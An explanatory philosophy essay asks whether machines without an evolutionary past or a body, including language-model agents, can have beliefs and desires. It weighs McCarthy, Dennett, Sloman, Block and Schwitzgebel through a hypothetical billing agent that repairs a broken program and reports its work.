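# Can a machine without a biological past or a body have beliefs and desires?

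## What is at issue when a machine is said to believe or want something

The question of whether a machine can have beliefs and desires arises partly because people already talk as though it can. They say that missiles seek heat and that a computer is trying to find its printer. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, someone holds dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor, and the thermostat "takes" the room to be colder than it is and turns on the furnace by mistake. Such words, along with "believes", "wants" and "intends", are mentalistic predicates, which ascribe a mental state to something. Hardly anyone objects to them in casual use, but the dispute in the philosophy of mind is over whether they could be literally true of a machine, given that machines did not evolve, often have little contact with the things their words describe, and have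 no living bodies.

### Attitudes and what they are about

Belief and desire are the standard examples of propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, such as that it is hot outside, and it is either true or false. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. Someone may believe that it is hot outside, want it to be, or think there is an even chance that it is. The proposition is the content of the state, meaning what the state is about. An observer who knows only the content knows little about the state. An AI system that believes a war has begun is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, though both states are about a war.

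Beliefs and desires relate to the world differently, as Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in 1957 with a shopping list, an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. A customer shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down whatever goes into the bag. The two lists may match. But if the bag doesn't match the customer's list, the customer has made a mistake in the shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has to correct the list. A belief is like the detective's list in that it represents how things are, guides action accordingly, and is false if things are otherwise. A desire is like the customer's list in that it represents how things are to be, or ranks outcomes, and moves its owner towards them.

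Beliefs and desires both have intentionality, the philosopher's word for being about something. It has no special link with intending to do things. Many things that are not mental states have it too. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, lists names, the lines on a street map and the needle of a car's fuel gauge. Philosophers usually call the intentionality of such things derived. A book about Napoleon, for example, is about him because people wrote it, and read it, in a language they share. But someone's belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo is about Napoleon without needing a reader to make it so. That belief has original intentionality, which Speaks defines as "intentionality not explicable in terms of other intentional phenomena".

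A thermostat's states are hard to classify as having either original intentionality or the derived kind that a book gets from its writers and readers. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) ascribes to a simple thermostat only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. Unlike a book, a thermostat acts on its states, turning on the furnace whether or not anybody reads the dial. Yet the reason for saying that those states are about the room, and not just the metal in the sensor, seems to be that people built the thermostat to heat rooms. McCarthy conceded that the inner structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp distinction between original and derived intentionality, arguing that natural selection produced the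 original kind. Those who keep the distinction have to explain which side of it a machine falls on, and why.

### Useful, true, and about what?

Much confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether it is useful to describe a machine as having beliefs and desires, whether that description is true, and what gives such states their content.

Usefulness is the easiest to establish. McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when its complete code is available, because its state at a given moment is usually hard to observe and a full simulation may be too slow to help. He gave the example of a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If a user complains that the system will not run his job, a technician might suppose that it believes he has just had his turn or has used up his quota. The technician can test these hypotheses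 while knowing little about the system's internal workings.

Being able to predict a system by ascribing beliefs to it does not show that it believes anything. We can predict the path of water running downhill by saying that it "tries" to reach the bottom, but few would credit the water with a goal. For McCarthy, an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but almost entirely useless. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes whether current AI systems have mental states from whether it is appropriate for users to attribute such states to them. On one view he examines, the systems have no mental states, but users can appropriately attribute them, as we do to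 characters in a novel.

Two positions avoid the question of whether it is true that a machine believes or wants something. Eliminativists hold that nobody, including humans, has beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. If they are right, machines raise no special question. Chalmers, more moderately, suggests less loaded words, such as "models" for beliefs and "goals" for desires. He says a thermostat may lack propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense but still plausibly represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. These words make the argument about minds less contentious, but they don't resolve the question of content, since a model has to be a model *of* something.

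Speaks sets out that last question most clearly. If someone believes that grass is green, we can ask what makes the state a belief rather than a wish or a supposition, and separately what makes it about grass and greenness. McCarthy answered both questions together. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that the machine, when in state *s*, believes the sentence *p*. McCarthy proposed criteria for comparing candidates for *B* rather than a definition of it. The beliefs that *B* ascribes should include the obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as observations come in, be as consistent as possible, and, together with the ascribed goals, account for what the machine does. A *B* that does this with fewer beliefs is better, which is why the criteria favor ascribing none to stones. McCarthy expected, without offering a proof, that two very different ascriptions would almost never meet the criteria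 equally well, just as a reasonably long cryptogram almost never has two solutions. Many who think that machines need a past or a connection to the world would reply that a system could meet all the criteria even if its states were about nothing.

Consciousness is a separate question. A state is conscious, in the sense philosophers find hardest to explain, when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Beliefs do not obviously need to be conscious in this sense. Chalmers remarks that he believes Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and Shevlin notes that psychologists routinely appeal to unconscious attitudes and motives. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that genuine intentionality requires consciousness, but they have to argue for this because it does not follow from the meaning of "belief".

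### A machine made of text

The question is now urgent because of language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer and act. Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, a word or piece of a word). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The network consists of many small computing units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights. During pretraining, the network predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make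 the right word more probable. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of answers ranked by people or another model, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

Such a model only continues text by itself. Developers turn it into a language agent by connecting it to memory, plans and tools, so that it can pursue a task over many steps. An ordinary program puts the task and a list of available commands in the model's input, and the model generates some text. If the text contains a command, such as one to open a file, the program executes it, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The model can also write notes to a file, and the program can add them to the input hours later, when the earlier text is no longer there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that act in the world with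 limited human oversight, and lists ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code among its examples.

Suppose a program that calculates what customers owe each night has been failing for a week. The company gives an agent of this kind, the "billing agent", the job of fixing the program and writing to the accounts department once the bills are right. The agent has no camera, microphone or limbs. It receives error records, program code and messages from staff as text, and it can send only text back. Over several hours it tests three possible explanations, rejects two, and writes in its notes that the table of exchange rates is out of date. It asks an employee where the rates come from, replaces the table, runs the program again and reports the result. The staff say that the agent believed the table was out of date and wanted the bills to be correct.

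### What it did, what it could do, and how

Three kinds of fact might bear on whether the staff are right: the agent's behaviour, its capability and its organisation. Its behaviour is what it has done, including the tests, the notes and the repaired table. Its capability is what it can do across an open range of situations, including new ones, such as whether it would have found the fault if the tax rules had been wrong instead of the exchange rates, or what it would have done if the employee had named the wrong supplier. A record of behaviour is evidence of capability but never guarantees it, because a system with any finite record could still fail on the next case. The agent's organisation is how it does these things. A single internal state representing the out-of-date table might lie behind both the repair and the message to accounts, or two unconnected processes might happen to produce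 results that agree. Chalmers similarly distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which works from a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines its internal workings.

Functionalism, the best-known theory of mind that leaves room for machines, defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. In the stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls simplistic, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, moaning and a desire to be rid of it. Some kind of nerve activity may play that role in people, and silicon might play it in an android. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe a belief roughly as a state that evidence typically produces, that the believer relies on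 in further reasoning, and that leads her to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true.

Functionalism grew out of the failure of a simpler idea, that believing something is just being disposed to behave in a certain way. Gene may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. A belief produces a particular action only in combination with desires and other beliefs, so an account of one state has to mention the others. Philosophers disagree about how much a system's internal workings matter. Representationalists say that a belief is an internal representation that helps to cause behaviour, so whether a system has beliefs depends on how it is organised. Their opponents say that a belief is a pattern of dispositions that systems with very different internal workings could share, which makes having beliefs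 much closer to having capabilities. Thermostats and chess computers used to count as believers only on the second view, if at all. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think that language models cast doubt on the assumption that machines can qualify only on that view, since the models' internal representations may be rich enough to satisfy stricter theories.

### The proposed disqualifications

The idea of a causal role, as just described, does not require a past or a living body, and a system that deals only in text may be able to fill such a role. Philosophers who think the billing agent could not believe anything, however well it worked, therefore tend to add a further condition.

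- The historical condition is that a system needs a certain kind of past, such as evolution or learning, to have mental states.
- The embedding condition is that a system's states can be about the world only if the right causal connections tie it to a physical world, through sensors and effectors or through other agents.
- The biological condition is that only something with a living body can believe or want anything.

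None of these is a fact about behaviour. Two billing agents could give the same output for every possible input, and so match in capability as well as in their records, even if one got its weights from training and the other from a freak accident at a chip factory. (Donald Davidson's Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, is the human version of this case.) The text going in and coming out could also be exactly the same if one agent worked for a real company while the other received invented error records and messages from a simulation, or, with some stretching of the example, if one ran on living tissue and the other on chips.

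Watching the agents for longer would therefore not help. An investigator could find out which agent was which by checking the training records or the other end of the cable, but most of those facts are already known about the actual billing agent. Everyone agrees that it runs on chips, that it did not evolve and that its weights came from training. People disagree about whether such facts bear on belief and desire, and settling that takes an argument. One view is that they do not, because only what a system can do now and in the future matters.

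## The argument that present and future capabilities are enough

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, took this view in *Semantics in an Intelligent Control System* (1994). Some philosophers reserve the word "belief" for things that evolved, which Sloman called "linguistic imperialism". People already have a rich vocabulary for explaining what someone does by what she thinks and wants. If a robot worked in the same way, using that vocabulary regardless of the robot's history would save us from having to invent a second one to do the same job. Sloman credited the underlying point to R. A. Young's *The Mentality of Robots* (1994). As Sloman reports him, Young held that a system's potential for future action, rather than its history, matters to whether it has a mind.

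Every rule for "believe" and "want" would carry over to the second vocabulary. Suppose the company's staff agree to say that the billing agent "m-believed" the table was out of date and "m-wanted" the bills to be correct. An agent that m-believes a table is out of date and m-wants correct bills will replace the table if it can. Telling it that the supplier has changed gives it a new m-belief, and bad evidence tends to give it false ones.

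The inconvenience of a second vocabulary doesn't show that having beliefs is independent of having a certain past. A shopkeeper could get by with a single word for real banknotes and perfect forgeries, since both buy the same groceries, but a forgery is still a forgery because of who printed it. Sloman needs "belief" to work like "poison" instead, which applies to arsenic whether it came from a mine or a laboratory. Some mentalistic predicates clearly do depend on the past. Nobody can remember a meeting that never took place, however vivid the impression. Sloman's case therefore has to rest on something particular to belief and desire.

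Sloman (2002) later argued in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* that our ordinary mental concepts presuppose an architecture, meaning an arrangement of parts that process information. He also argued that they are cluster concepts, which combine several features without a fixed rule about which of them a thing must have. If belief is such a concept, ordinary usage may not settle whether a machine with most of the features but no evolutionary past has beliefs. Anyone who insists that it does, or that it doesn't, is then proposing a rule.

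### The argument in steps

A fuller version of the argument has three premises.

1. People use "believes" and "wants" to explain and predict what a system does, and to work out how to influence it.
2. Whether those uses succeed depends on the system's capabilities, however it came by them. (Philosophers who think it matters how a system produces its behaviour deny that capabilities are the whole story.)
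3. Two systems with the same capabilities therefore differ in nothing that "believes" and "wants" track. (Defenders of the historical and embedding conditions deny this.)
4. So if a machine has the capabilities that make it right to say that a person believes and wants things, the machine believes and wants things too, whatever its past.

Few people would deny that the first premise describes one use of these words. Some would add that we also use them to judge whether someone has got things right. When the staff say the agent believed the table was out of date, they imply that the agent was right or wrong about a particular table. An opponent of the argument can then ask what made the agent's state about that table.

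Critics of the second premise often imagine a huge table of stored replies that passes every test anyone has thought of. Sloman's emphasis on architecture suggests that he would not want to rely on outward performance alone either.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. This premise follows from the first two only if the words track nothing except what makes their everyday use succeed, and the banknote shows that this is not true of every word. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function of the mechanisms that produce or use it, and these theories usually derive that function from a history of evolution or learning. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* explains that, on this view, a duplicate of Donald Davidson formed by chance would either have mental states without content or have no mental states at all, except perhaps conscious feelings.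 The paper also mentions an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalistic theories of mind, in which this consequence was the biggest obstacle to their accepting teleosemantics. This is some evidence that the third premise matches how many philosophers think about belief, though a theory with enough support might justify rejecting this intuition.

### Two meanings of "future capabilities"

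Young's phrase "potential for future action" could refer to powers a system has now for dealing with situations it has not yet met. A glass that nobody has dropped is fragile today because it would break if dropped, and the billing agent's ability to find a mistake in the tax rules would be a present power of the same kind. The phrase could also refer to powers the system lacks and would acquire later through practice, further training or new equipment. For example, next year the company might connect the agent to its bank, and the developers might train it to audit accounts.

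Only the capabilities a system already has clearly support the claim that it believes something now. If Maria believes that the bridge is closed, she is already disposed to take the other road, warn her neighbour, and be surprised if a car comes across. She could also learn Danish next year, but that doesn't give her any beliefs about Danish grammar now. If capabilities that a system might acquire were enough, almost any computer would believe almost anything, since somebody could load a suitable program onto it. The ability to learn is itself a present capability, and perhaps a reason to take the idea that a system has a mind more seriously, but it is no reason to credit the system with the particular beliefs it would go on to form.

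The capabilities that matter to belief are those a system would use when the occasion arose, as an example from McCarthy's own house illustrates. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that they were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither had made a mistake. A valve was stuck, so the controls could not shut off the hot water. The family worked around this by turning the whole system off until the house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy points out that the heating system was physically capable of doing this, even if it had neither the knowledge nor the will. All its switches could have gone into the right positions, but nothing in the system would have put them there when the valve stuck.

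A belief doesn't depend on what actually happens later, either. Suppose the company permanently shuts down the billing agent just after it writes in its notes that the table is out of date. If the agent believed this a moment earlier, the shutdown doesn't change that. Whether it believed this depends on what it would have done if it had kept running, and its record is only evidence of that. A copy started this morning with the same weights and notes would have no record of past behavior, but on Young's view it would believe exactly what the original believes.

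### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy applies the same idea to a thermostat, a machine so simple that nothing about it is hidden. On his test, an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. If I am told that someone in the next room believes it is too cold there, I learn that she is in a state that responds to the temperature and that, given what she wants, will probably lead her to turn up the heating. If I am told the same about a thermostat, I learn something similar.

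The notation *B*(*s*, *p*), which means that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, does not include the machine's past. It therefore assigns the same beliefs to two thermostats of the same kind, in the same surroundings and the same state, even if one has controlled a furnace for years and the other left the factory this morning. The surroundings can matter, because McCarthy judges whether *B* is a good notion of belief for a machine *M* in a world *W*. A reader could count the past as part of *W*, but McCarthy makes no use of it there.

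McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it only three beliefs about the room and one goal. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on, the weather, or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. A belief about Waterloo would explain nothing the thermostat does, so his preference for fewer beliefs rules it out. When several ascriptions are reasonably good, McCarthy credits the machine only with the beliefs common to all of them.

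McCarthy thinks ascribing beliefs to thermostats is almost useless in practice, but he finds one modest benefit. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same description in terms of beliefs applies to all of them.

One of McCarthy's cases is awkward for a view that leaves history out. Suppose someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. The thermostat can no longer do anything about the cold, but McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help whoever repairs it. He argues that we are entitled to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. But calling something broken seems to imply that it was supposed to do something, and what a thermostat is supposed to do seems to depend on why people made it. A defender of the capability argument can reply that the sensor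 still responds to the room and that the thermostat would run the furnace again if someone rejoined the wires, and that both are facts about its present state. This reply works for a cut wire, but it needs some limit on which repairs count, since with enough rewiring a toaster could control the furnace too.

McCarthy's most ambitious example concerns robots living inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their eight neighbours. The grid can contain working computers, and McCarthy imagines some that study their world and compete or cooperate. Each knows the physics exactly and can even have a record of how everything began, but it cannot calculate what the others will do, because a simulation of the world run inside that world falls behind it. There can't be a general shortcut either, because a robot that had one could predict its own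 future and then do something else. McCarthy concludes, without a proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. He takes this to suggest that much of the structure of the human mind is not an accident of evolution, and that anything able to solve such problems must have that structure, whether it was designed or evolved. If he is right, evolution is only one way to produce the structure, which makes the historical condition look less natural. It does not refute the condition, because the robots might need to treat one another as believers without being believers.

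### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett goes further than McCarthy and argues that if we need to treat something as a believer, it is one. He introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance ignores most of this and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. This is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has gears or chips inside, but if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, they have to return to the physical stance. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

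The intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behavior in four steps. The predictor first decides to treat the system as rational, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Next she works out what it ought to want, on the same basis. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For the second step, Dennett suggests attributing to the system a belief in every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available.

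Applying this to the billing agent takes a minute or so. The agent has read the error records and a message that the company changed its supplier of exchange rates in March, so it ought to believe that the supplier changed. It has received no information about the weather outside the office, which is irrelevant to its task. Given that task, it ought to want the bills to be right. The predictor can therefore expect it to check the table against the new supplier's rates before it writes to the accounts department. If the employee names the wrong supplier, the agent will probably form a false belief. Dennett's account explains this too, because the false belief comes from a true one, that the employee gave that name. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about the network's weights, and she uses the agent's past only to estimate what it can now do.

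Dennett claims that a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity needs nothing more to be a believer in the fullest sense. An obvious objection is that the strategy then works on everything. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He answers that we already knew it would and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the strategy gave us no new predictive power. By contrast, the strategy is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and many computers will do.

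That answer invites another objection, because what is practical depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians clever enough to predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They could predict us without attributing beliefs to us, as engineers can with thermostats, so we might be believers only from a human point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They would still miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it if they did not see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

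He illustrates the pattern with a contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will stop for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating everything that happens on the way, including how the car slows at a junction five miles away and so avoids a collision. To a Martian without the idea of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic.

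Dennett denies that belief is just a manner of speaking. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is, in his words, "perfectly objective". He accepts that there may be no fact about exactly what a self-deceived person believes. He also accepts that two interpretations might fit a person's behaviour about equally well, though how well each one fits is still an objective matter.

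The Martian example shows that there is a real pattern in what people do, but an opponent can accept this and still deny that having beliefs consists only in displaying that pattern. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett holds that an intentional explanation should also unify things that a mechanical account would leave unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything that all these episodes share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks. A thermostat's behaviour leaves an intentional explanation little to unify, since the same simple mechanism closes the switch every time.

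Dennett reaches a similar result by asking what a thermostat's states are about. The same control device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states hardly concern heat. A more capable version might see that occupants are shivering, know enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and choose and buy its own fuel. The more the device can do, the fewer other jobs it could be switched to without rebuilding, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. On this account, capabilities largely determine what a system's states are about.

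Even on Dennett's view, the third premise holds for whether a system has beliefs but not always for which things they are about. He allows that your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your own cellar, and not an identical one elsewhere, because of your actual connections to the world. He makes a similar point with a vending machine moved to another country. So two systems with exactly the same capabilities could both believe that a boiler is on, but their beliefs could be about different boilers. Dennett gives evolution a smaller part. He says it explains why the strategy works so well on people, just as good design explains why it works on thermostats.

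### Agent or device?

If the success of the intentional stance is a matter of fact, it should be measurable. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to measure it by comparing two descriptions of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. An observer calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each description, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, to work out which description is more likely.

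The argument starts from three examples in Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. A program that plays games is easier to describe as an agent. For example, the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays go, can play well by simply reacting to the board. But a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

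A small calculation shows how the evidence adds up. Suppose a triangle moves around a grid, one square at a time, in any of four directions, and there is a balloon in one corner. A sceptical observer puts the odds that the triangle is pursuing the balloon at 1 to 99. If it is, it will make the best move each time with probability 0.9. If it is not, it moves at random, and any particular move has probability 0.25. The observer then watches ten moves, each of which is the single best move towards the balloon. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6, so the final odds are

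(1 ÷ 99) × 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 365,600 ÷ 99 ≈ 3,700 to 1.

After ten moves, a strong presumption against a goal has become near certainty that the triangle has one. If one of the ten moves were wrong, the odds in favor of a goal would still be about 137 to 1, assuming that a goal-seeker that makes a mistake is equally likely to go in any of the three wrong directions.

Orseau and colleagues start from even odds between the agent and device descriptions, and use a richer set of devices, which react to whatever is in front of them and to their own last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favored the agent description by more than 900 to 1. They also favored it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by merely reacting. The test firmly classed a triangle as a device when it turned whenever it met a wall, even though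 such a triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

A figure like 3,700 to 1 depends heavily on which alternatives the observer considered. The 0.25 in the calculation represents only random movement. If the ten moves lay in a straight line, the hypothesis that the triangle was a device moving straight ahead would predict them just as well, and the moves would give no reason to prefer the goal. In one of the experiments, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the agents under consideration could have only one goal each, the device description came out far more probable. When they could switch goals, the agent description came out ahead by an even larger margin, though the path was the same. A triangle that moved at random for a hundred steps was classified as a device with a probability of 92%, although neither description fitted it well, because the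 test allows only those two. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it reflects the observer's assumptions as well as the system.

The two descriptions are also compatible. A device can be any mapping from inputs to outputs, including one that works out the best route to a balloon and follows it. The billing agent is a device in this sense, but it can still pursue a goal.

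Ten moves are also only a record of behaviour. To learn about the triangle's capabilities, an observer would have to move the balloon or block the corridor and see whether the triangle found another way. Even if it did, the observer still wouldn't know whether anything in the triangle represents the balloon, which many philosophers would require before crediting it with a belief about where the balloon is. In the experiments, the experimenters could dictate the triangle's moves through the simulator, so a path that earned it a near-certain verdict of "agent" could come entirely from their own goal rather than from any capability of the triangle.

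## Whether it matters how the behaviour is produced

The experimenters who dictated the triangle's moves supplied the goal it seemed to have. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose programmers supply its side of every conversation in advance. Block uses it to argue that whether a system thinks depends on how it produces its behaviour, and not only on what it can do. This is a condition on internal organisation, so two machines that always act alike could differ in whether they meet it. The condition does not require biology, since silicon might meet it as well as nerve cells do.

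### A machine that looks everything up

Block begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stricter view, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all. He specifies a capacity so that the view includes people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid.

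To build Block's machine, programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the second party always responds sensibly. They might keep the replies consistent by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a remark, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types its fourth. It does nothing else. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly to anything the questioner types during the hour.

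The list would be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of only 100 words, the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰,

whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. Block also describes a more economical version that stores a single reply to each thing the questioner might say. If the questioner supplies half the words and may say anything, that version still needs about 10²⁰⁰ branches.

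Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because one conceivable case of a capacity without intelligence is enough to refute the view that intelligence simply *is* that capacity. To support his verdict that the machine is unintelligent, he describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as elementary. His objection therefore doesn't depend on a fact about the machine's past, as the chess comparison might suggest by implying that the machine fails because its cleverness came from someone else.

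One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Questions about current events could expose such a fault, since a list of responses compiled last year would not cover this morning's news. Block answers that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years but can still think. He also extends the example beyond conversation, to a robot whose eyes transmit pictures made of black and white dots. The robot can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each.

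### What tests cannot establish

Sloman's *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) also discusses a lookup table, but finds a different fault in it. He imagines a programmer who has foreseen the questions that people actually ask. The machine passes their tests but could still fail on the next question, since no finite set of tests can establish an ability that covers an open range of cases. Sloman compares this with Searle's example of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a program by hand. That person may get bored or make a slip, but the table is unreliable in a deeper way, because it has no way to answer a question that nobody anticipated.

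Sloman concludes that taking the intentional stance based on behaviour alone is risky, and that we need the design stance to justify the intentional stance. Suppose an engineer examines how the billing agent works. She has reason to expect it to handle a kind of fault it has never encountered if she finds that it works out where a program gets its data and checks each source, but reason to doubt this if she finds a list of last year's faults with a repair beside each.

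So far, this only restates the capability argument more carefully, since the engineer looks inside to find out what the agent would do in untested cases. Block's machine is a harder case because an engineer who understood it would be certain that it would answer every question sensibly for at least an hour. If organisation matters only as evidence of capability, she should conclude that the machine thinks.

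A defender of the capability argument might object that the machine has a time limit. Block replies that people have one too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The defender might answer that death only interrupts a person's ability to converse, whereas the machine's table runs out. Block grants that people may have an unlimited capacity in this idealised sense. But he says that describing this capacity requires distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motives, which a behaviourist isn't entitled to do.

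Sloman can consider how behaviour is produced because he is not a behaviourist. In the same paper he says that a machine cannot assign meanings as we do unless its architecture distinguishes beliefs from desires, plans and suppositions. The capability argument can be defended against Block's machine if the relevant capabilities include internal ones of this kind, such as the ability to use one piece of information for many purposes. This is a significant concession, since two systems with identical outputs could then differ in what they believe, but it does not make belief depend on the machine's past or body.

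The ordinary use of "believes" gives the concession some support. When the staff cite what the agent believed to explain both the repair and the message to accounts, they seem to mean that the two had a single source. Deleting that source would change both, along with the agent's answer to a curious colleague, whereas deleting an entry from Block's list would change one reply in one conversation. His machine does keep track of its place in the list, and all its later replies depend on that place. But the place represents the entire conversation so far, and no part of it concerns exchange rates in particular.

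Dennett suggested to Block that a capacity should count as intelligence only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that this condition already makes intelligence depend on processing. He adds that people may not meet it if they must avoid such growth altogether, and that some variant of his machine might meet it if postponing the growth for long enough is sufficient. He also thinks an unintelligent machine could avoid exponential growth, such as a computer that answers as you would by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and a functionalist could reply that such a detailed simulation would reproduce the organisation of your mind.

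Size is a more useful consideration for actual machines than Block allows. A network with ten trillion weights stores 10¹³ numbers, far fewer than 10²⁰⁰ branches. If it responds sensibly across most of those branches, it must reuse the same stored material. This rules out pure lookup, but not a collection of simple shortcuts that work most of the time. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people attribute the performance of language models to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching.

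### If the surface settles the matter

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that organisation of this kind is not part of what belief is. Superficialism about belief is the view that readily observed facts entirely determine whether someone believes something. The behaviourist version implies that a solid balsa-wood entity would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always outwardly act and react as a person with that belief does. Schwitzgebel presumes that no such entity is physically possible. His own version counts more than outward behaviour as superficial. He takes a belief to be a pattern in how someone is disposed to act, consciously experience things, and form further thoughts and intentions. In his view, the brain states and low-level architecture that sustain this pattern are not part of the belief.

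He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. Something in her brain no doubt explains this, but a person with exactly the same tendencies and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel's best argument is about what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same tendencies but such an unusual inner architecture that a strict theorist will say only that he "schmelieves" it. Anyone choosing birthday presents for them would want a word for what they have in common, and would also use it for new acquaintances whose architecture she knows nothing about. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" either is that word or should be. The argument resembles Sloman's complaint about having to invent a second vocabulary for robots, and the forged banknote is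 a problem for both, since things that serve the same purposes can still differ in kind. But Schwitzgebel's comparison already includes Jordan's feelings and private thoughts, so it is hard to say what else anyone would want to know before agreeing that Jordan believes the dungarees are hideous.

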